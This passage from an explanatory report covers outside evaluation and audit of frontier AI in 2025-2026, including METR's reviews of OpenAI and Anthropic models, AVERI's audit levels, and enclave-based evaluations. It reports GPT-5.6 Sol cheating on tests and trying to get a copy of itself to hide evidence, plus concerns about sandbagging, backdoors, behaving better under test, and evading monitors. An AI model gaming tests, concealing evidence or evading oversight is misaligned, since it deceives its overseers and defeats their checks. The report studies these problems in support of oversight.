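- METR wanted to know how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability. OpenAI added graphs for a version that it had trained not to refuse.
- METR asked how scores in biology and hacking rose when the model had more computing power to work out its answers. OpenAI provided this for one test.

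METR's last urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model "High", with a justification. OpenAI did not publish any, explaining that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

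OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table adds up to 8, probably because METR considered the request for criteria only partly met. OpenAI adopted 5 of the 7 recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, but only 2 of the 6 on further tests. It did not adopt the suggested safeguard. An earlier version of the guidelines for reviewers had included safeguards, but the final version did not. An appendix to the model card lists the recommendations OpenAI did not adopt, and OpenAI gave METR its reasons.

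OpenAI's refusal to share its criteria with METR was the most serious one. OpenAI's researchers reported that even the maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was itself below "High", and that this contributed to the decision to release the model. METR could help make those measurements more accurate, but it couldn't judge whether the threshold for "High" was sensible because OpenAI never disclosed it.

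METR published its account in October, after OpenAI had reviewed it. METR kept its conclusions but made one substantive cut. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison of the published study with the earlier draft, because drafts are confidential. The comparison showed how OpenAI had followed up the request for clear criteria, which was the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met.

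### AEF-1, a standard from the evaluators

Developers had so far set most of these terms, but evaluators began to write some of their own. Transluce hosted the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, in San Diego. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the speakers included Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and people from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The organisers said they would release a new standard for independent evaluations at the event.

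The forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November says that METR staff contributed to AEF-1. They also contributed to STREAM, which sets out what companies should report about their own tests and so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons.

AEF-1 addresses problems that recurred in the year's contracts. The standard covers how evaluators work, so it could not have supplied the threshold missing from the gpt-oss review. A network of evaluators also can't compel a developer to accept its terms, though members can refuse work that doesn't meet them, or at least tell readers what the terms were. METR was already disclosing its terms. Its autumn reports on gpt-oss and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both open with a note on independence that discloses the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's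 right to approve the text.

### The reports of 2026

METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it reported on in June 2026, than ARC had to GPT-4. METR (2026) could use the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its own harness and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

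Even so, METR could not get a reliable measurement because the model cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to extract information about secret tests, and in another it recovered source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

The result depended on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
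|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the range in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may be right, but it depended more on the developer's evidence than METR's conclusion about GPT-5 did.

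METR found the misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about them, so METR thought the company would probably notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a later model that seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In one of the incidents, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that no traditional pre-deployment evaluation could settle whether a model had learned to avoid detection, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Evaluators began to get some of that access when they worked inside the companies.

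METR was also more open about its contract. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the text only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still supported the arrangement as a way to try out third-party evaluation without the friction of formal oversight.

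METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, under an unpaid agreement and with 10 business days of API access. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The second question at least covers the period before the launch, which METR had said its GPT-5 evaluation came too late to affect. METR used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

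METR called its evaluation of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 preliminary and gave it a narrower scope than its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had given a view on whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, but it did not try to verify whether Opus 5.5 complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also did not assess Opus 5.5's alignment, meaning whether it reliably does what its developer intends.

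METR wrote the first draft of the published text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version, which appears in the system card. In the opening summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace its researchers and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That is compatible with METR's account, but METR had not tested the determination itself.

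Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators that tested the model before release. It then reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier Anthropic model on the company's own automated alignment test, a subject METR's evaluation did not cover.

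## January 2026: A definition of a frontier AI audit, with levels of rigour

Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, until October 2024. On 15 January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that wants all leading AI developers to undergo outside audits. He and colleagues published their proposal for such audits at the same time.

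Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls AVERI a think tank that will also run some pilot audits. It does not plan to become an audit firm. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The donors include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, current and former non-executive employees of AI companies, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. The insurer also writes standards for AI, and it has a commercial interest in AVERI's success because audits could show whether companies follow those standards.

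AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. It does accept free use of models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What the definition covers

In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, an outside party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep and secure access to information that isn't public. "Frontier" means general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best. The proposal is mainly for developers that don't release their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

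Brundage and colleagues wrote that this kind of auditing did not yet exist. Yet they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels, so their claim is about the fuller kinds of audit. When they surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, assessments were one-off, and few looked at how a company makes decisions.

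The audit should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues leave out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

They want auditors to assess the whole company, because an auditor who assesses a model correctly can still misjudge its developer. A company's main product may be well controlled while its staff use a different model with much broader permissions. The company may give the product a new tool the week after the audit, or relax one of its filters. Or its public service may be secure while its training computers are not, so a thief could copy the weights and run the model without any safeguards.

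An auditor therefore has to examine the models, the computing hardware and the company's governance. Hardware matters because an undisclosed training run still uses chips, and unexplained chip use may reveal it. Governance includes who may approve a release, what happens after an incident, and whether staff cut corners. Evaluators saw far less than this under the 2025 contracts.

### AAL-1 to AAL-4

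An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Rough cost | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 | All frontier AI, as a minimum |
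| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial view of the inner workings of key systems | $1 million or more | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full view of all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Pilots at the leading companies |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Later pilots at the leading companies |

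At **AAL-1**, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, reads a limited set of documents about one system and interviews a few key staff. It accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. It can find abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious mismatches between the company's policies and its documents. A reader may conclude that a competent outsider looked at one system for a short time and found nothing obviously wrong. That conclusion soon goes out of date and is little evidence about the rest of the company. Kahn compares this level with the evaluations that developers already commission, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other industries would not call it an audit.

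An **AAL-2** auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It repeats a sample of the developer's tests, reads records of release decisions and past incidents, and asks staff in several departments how things work in practice. It checks most or all of the company's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. It also confirms that the model it tested is the one customers use. This work can expose sloppiness, selective reporting of favourable results, and policies that nobody follows. A reader could learn, for example, that the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its own release procedure. But the auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

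Brundage and colleagues suggest that one way to identify the developers that should aim for AAL-2 is to pick companies that have, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the state of the art.

At **AAL-3**, the auditor may examine any system, process or decision, and it reviews training runs and releases as they happen. Detailed records of computing use should let it detect a large hidden training run. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. A reader may treat the conclusion as very likely true. Sophisticated deception remains possible, for instance by insiders who have tampered with the monitoring, so a reader who expects the company to exploit every opening should not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

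Brundage and colleagues designed **AAL-4** with an agreement between the United States and China in mind, in which each side would want to rule out even fairly small secret training runs by the other. Several audit teams, chosen independently of one another, inspect sites without notice, and technicians destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting undisclosed computing. A reader of such an audit may conclude that auditors would quickly detect a serious violation, before it caused significant harm. Only a violation that used a completely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, should escape them.

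In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

### Why queries alone are too little

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an influential argument for giving auditors deep access. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access also lets the auditor see the model's weights, its activations (the internal signals it produces as it handles an input) and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output. "Grey-box" access lies in between. The paper also uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to the developer's documents, code, training data and internal test results.

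A model accepts too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. The tester may easily miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A tester with access to the model's gradients can run a program that adjusts an input step by step to make a harmful answer more likely.

A black-box tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a request fails, the tester can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. And a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging software without being able to read or change its source code.

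Some of them worked at Apollo Research, whose business is testing models and which stands to gain from better access. Their argument doesn't depend on that interest, and a reader can accept it without rejecting black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests because they show how a system behaves, work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. They need it most when black-box tests give a reassuring result, as ARC's tests of GPT-4 did.

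### A separate scale for access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) turns these distinctions into three access levels. Each level sets how much access to the model, information about it, and time evaluators get. The aim was to give a concrete meaning to the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

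At **AL1**, the evaluator can query several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. It can also read the model's chain of thought and switch off the filters. It learns in general terms what the training data contained and which safeguards the developer uses. It can't check the developer's assertions about its own test results. The evaluator has at least 20 business days and will probably find only the obvious vulnerabilities.

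At **AL2**, evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities that the model doesn't show when asked. They see the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word in its answer, which allows more precise estimates from fewer runs. They also see how the safety filters responded to each message, so they can probe the filters' weak spots instead of guessing where they are. The developer gives them a detailed description of how it ran its own tests.

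At **AL3**, the evaluator has access to the whole model, the developer's full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data, with more than 20 business days to work. It can look inside the model for signs of sandbagging and alter the model's internal state to expose behaviour that no ordinary prompt would trigger. It can also check the developer's published results against the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Most of the evidence that white-box access helps comes from open models. It would probably help similarly with the leading closed models, but this hasn't been demonstrated.

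Charnock and colleagues think AL1 could be enough for a minor update and AL2 for a model much more capable than the last. They suggest AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, but developers have often fallen short of AL1. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR's 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 were half the AL1 minimum.

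More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. An evaluator who has read all the training data may still find it very hard to detect a backdoor by querying the model, and a team with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of documentation.

The access levels (AL) and assurance levels (AAL) have similar names, but AL describes what an evaluator may see and AAL describes how far a reader can trust a conclusion about a company. The same number doesn't mean the same access on both scales either. An AAL-2 auditor sees some of the actual training data, for example, while an AL2 evaluator gets only a general description of it. An evaluator with six weeks of AL3 access to one model could still offer only limited assurance about the company, because it wouldn't have seen the company's other models or asked who approved them.

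Both scales include access to earlier versions of a model, and Apollo Research has some evidence that these versions matter. MINT Research describes a study in which Apollo further trained versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

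Apollo worries that such tendencies can emerge partway through training and be hidden by the time of release, so it wants outsiders to examine the intermediate versions of the model, the training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, an auditor would watch training this closely only at AAL-3 and above.

### Are there criteria to audit against?

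Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no agreed, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The laws they looked at generally required developers to have a safety policy but set few standards for its contents. They propose that auditors start with the company's own policies, existing regulations and good industry practice, and that experts develop criteria for newer risks.

Brundage calls AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for audits. He and his colleagues also want a non-profit body to inspect auditors and, if necessary, withdraw their credentials. The government would approve the body's standards. They base this proposal on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

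This is the weakest part of the proposal, since even an AAL-4 audit can't make up for a lax policy. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and pass marks, but hope readers will be able to compare different companies' audits. They recognise that rigid standards can turn an audit into box-ticking, while loose ones let a company shop around for a lenient auditor.

### Are there enough auditors?

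Few people know enough about both AI and governance to lead an audit, and Kahn notes that AI companies often lure them away with lucrative jobs. Brundage proposes building "dream teams" from accountants, security testers, staff of AI safety non-profits and academics, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. He and his colleagues also propose formal accreditation, and training for professors and graduate students who could audit part-time.

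Mixed teams are a good answer to the lack of people who can do everything, but they do less to ease the shortage of specialists. Conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool further, since many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares. They would let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

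Auditors might also turn down the riskiest systems, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than the fee. The paper therefore calls for some legal protection for audits done in good faith, provided that anyone harmed by a system can still hold the developer or the auditor liable.

Brundage and colleagues don't think it is enough to pay auditors the same fee whatever the result, since an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. According to MINT Research, Brundage has since suggested an industry fund or a rule that developers may pay their auditors but not choose them.

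### Can developers grant deep access safely?

Developers have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator might work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it gives to words. Criminals could also use leaked notes on how an evaluator got past the safeguards. As one remedy, Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues add monitored laptops, secure rooms on company premises, and auditors who work inside the company, as some supervisors of large banks and nuclear plants do.

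In August 2026, Google DeepMind, AVERI and three partners announced a pilot of a more technical solution, which Google DeepMind's researchers describe in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Usually either the evaluator shows the developer its test questions or the developer hands over its weights. The partners avoided both by using an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. MINT Research explains the steps:

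1. Google and AVERI approved the code that the enclave would run.
2. The hardware produced evidence that the enclave was running that code.
3. Google sent in the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI sent in encrypted questions from an unused part of a safety test by MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks.
4. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
5. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

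Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The encryption increased computing by less than 5%, and the main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review. AVERI took no payment.

The seal was imperfect because AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services signed the evidence that the enclave was genuine. The model was also small enough to run on one chip, while the largest models need many.

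The pilot was still a big advance on a 2024 demonstration that used five test questions and GPT-2, a model from 2019. It dealt with one of Casper and colleagues' objections, because a developer that never sees the questions can't train its model to pass them. But AVERI had only black-box access, which meant it could ask the model questions and read the answers but not look inside it. The pilot did not cover Google's safety decisions, and the partners published no score. Google had released the model a year earlier, so no launch depended on the result.

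### What happens after an audit

Under the proposal, the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's assurance that it was fair. The company could correct factual errors and fix problems before publication, so a favourable summary might follow much worse initial findings. If a company withheld information without good reason, the auditor should draw adverse conclusions. Any certificate would lapse or lose its grade when the company made an important change to the system.

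As in financial auditing, the auditor would verify claims but could not stop a release. Brundage thinks that requiring government approval before deployment will "rarely if ever" be right for AI.

Business customers, insurers and investors would put most of the pressure on a developer after a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues admit that this pressure has limits, because a developer that sells little to businesses, or keeps its models for its own use, would hardly feel it. They also want audits to be required for the AI that governments buy for areas such as health and defence. Illinois has since passed a law that will make audits compulsory for the largest developers.

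## 2026: Outside reviews of company risk reports and of incidents

A test result shows how a model behaved on the tasks an evaluator chose, but not how the developer's own staff use the model, whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved, or whether the developer has drawn sensible conclusions from its evidence. Some developers now address these matters in risk reports, which are written arguments, with evidence, about how much risk their models pose. Anthropic wrote a pilot report in 2025 and gave METR drafts to review. By November 2026, METR had reviewed four more of Anthropic's arguments.

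METR had already argued in a January 2025 post that testing before public release is not an adequate framework for managing risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released. By that November, METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and to combine these assessments into public reports on the industry.

### The pilot review of October 2025

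Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. They argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. They also argued more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

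According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared:

- the risk report without redactions
- a draft critique of it by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team
- sample data from the alignment assessments behind the Claude 4 system card
- the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy
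- answers to an assurance checklist like the one METR had used for GPT-5, which METR could not publish

METR then followed up on particular statements. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic answered some of these questions in writing and others in calls with staff. METR could therefore question the people who had done the work, which was an improvement on its GPT-5 evaluation, where it had relied on OpenAI's written assertions.

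Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, the passages it planned to remove from the published version. METR looked at what kind of information Anthropic was removing, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research.

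METR found the redactions reasonable. It said it was useful that Anthropic had marked each one in place and that an outsider had confirmed this, because readers could then trust that nothing else was missing. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and Anthropic added a general description. Readers still could not see the evidence, but they knew what kind it was and that someone outside the company had read it.

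METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It mainly disagreed with the claim about hidden reasoning. It thought Opus 4 might be capable of simpler kinds of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal, though METR considered this unlikely and did not think it created much risk.

Anthropic revised its risk report in response to METR's review before anyone outside the two organisations had read the review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic's revisions dealt with many of the objections, and it answered others directly, while METR added some new ones. Public readers therefore got a better risk report, but also a milder review than Anthropic's first draft had warranted. Brundage and colleagues counted this review as an AAL-1 audit.

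### March 2026: agreement with weaker evidence

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second (METR, 2026). By then the model had been publicly available for weeks.

Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had redacted and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR again thought the redactions were justified overall, but it corrected some of the labels Anthropic had given them. For instance, Anthropic had labeled four redactions as protecting intellectual property, and METR pointed out that one of these contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property.

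METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major objections to the argument. First, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how far this affected its alignment tests. METR also knew that these tests had missed some clearly misaligned, though not severe, behaviour, so it suspected that they had missed other things. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Its main evidence was a small survey of employees. METR was left uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

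METR dropped or softened several other objections after Anthropic privately sent more information. After Anthropic described further checks and a human review, for example, METR became less concerned that training might reward a model for seeking power. Reviews should work this way, but readers could not examine the information that changed METR's mind.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably did worse on it than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability that the experiment measured, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

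METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

### May 2026: a conclusion without adequate support

METR's most negative review concerned a section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. An AI that can do research by itself could speed up the development of dangerous technologies, including more capable AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe this way was very low. METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

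Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in any important field. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it understood AI research best. It concluded that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the risk from automated research of any kind was very low.

Anthropic's models scored so high on most of its autonomy tests that the results no longer distinguished one model from a better one, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

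Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That was inaccurate. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not say.

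Correcting the count would not have saved the argument, because METR had more serious objections to the survey:

- **The answers were too coarse.** An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was close to zero would both have chosen the lowest option. Even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a substantial risk.
- **People judge such questions badly.** METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and this experience made it doubt that employees could estimate AI's effect on their own work accurately. It was especially sceptical about their ability to guess what a model they had barely used might do with better tools.
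- **The wording leaned towards a reassuring answer.** Anthropic told participants at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs on whether it could rule out ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- **Only the worrying answers got a second look.** Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it received only summaries of these conversations.
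- **Sixteen people is a small sample.**

METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning that a survey could not have filled. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could be dangerous well before that point. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the overall direction, research might still speed up enormously. Anthropic also had not argued explicitly that AI research would be automated sooner than other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted Anthropic to show it, for example by comparing AI with human experts in several fields.

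METR broke the argument into five claims and judged the reasoning behind each one separately from whether it agreed:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields, with AI research as the early indicator | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
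| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Yes |

METR called none of its objections critical, the grade it reserved for problems severe enough to make it reject the main conclusion. But it said this was because it had evidence from outside Anthropic. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do research by itself in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it could. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low. The additional material that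 Anthropic shared privately, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 made, was not enough to change that.

Months of uneventful public use can reassure people about a model only after its release, so they can't justify the decision to release it. METR's agreement with the conclusion therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic had shown enough in February.

#### What Anthropic changed

METR began the review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement to the report. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions, one reviewing the report as it stood and one accounting for revisions it expected Anthropic to make. It published both on 8 May and recommended the first to readers.

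METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one participant had never directly answered the question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's software. Anthropic had asked employees only about modest improvements, so omitting the word slightly overstated what the survey had ruled out. Expecting these changes, METR removed one significant issue and one minor issue from its updated review. It kept all its other objections to the survey and the logic, and its verdict that the evidence was inadequate.

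METR also recommended that future surveys use a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for a chance of less than 1% or a box in which employees could write a percentage. It wanted Anthropic to report measurements that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently, over time, its training methods used computing power.

Anthropic's agreement with METR let it redact sensitive information from the review and, because the two sides were still trying out the process, block publication entirely. Anthropic did neither. It had also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if none had appeared.

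METR's review could not affect the release of Opus 4.6, which was already public, and it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. METR describes no point at which Anthropic had to answer the criticism or hold back a model until it had better evidence. METR's verdict did not have the legal and contractual force of an auditor's opinion. The review produced public criticism, two expected corrections to the text, and advice that Anthropic did not have to follow.

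### The August report and METR's return

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among recent changes to the company's policy, along with changes to redactions and to how the company reviews these reports. The threshold is now based on the speed of research. METR had argued in May that faster research could be dangerous even without full automation. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. The change is in line with METR's criticism, but that doesn't prove METR caused it.

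The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. Anthropic arranged METR's reviews itself.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again redact or veto the text, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The blogger thezvi wrote in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

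The review of the section on automated research was far more thorough. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of its sources, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, staff surveys, spending on AI agents over time, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Two of Anthropic's leading researchers on the subject met with METR frequently. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

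METR could therefore use the kinds of evidence whose absence it had criticised in May. It could look at how quickly successive models had improved, so it no longer had to rely on 16 people's opinions about whether a model could replace a colleague.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* came out on 5 November, together with a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also concluded that the public risk report understated the acceleration already under way.

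METR's best estimate was that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it considered 1.3 and 3 times as fast plausible too. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Rodriguez gives METR's best guess as about 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

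An estimate of about twice the earlier pace is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, and the range extends well to either side, so METR's word "plausible" fits the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR also warned that progress on tasks a computer can grade might overstate progress on messier work.

#### More access, more redactions

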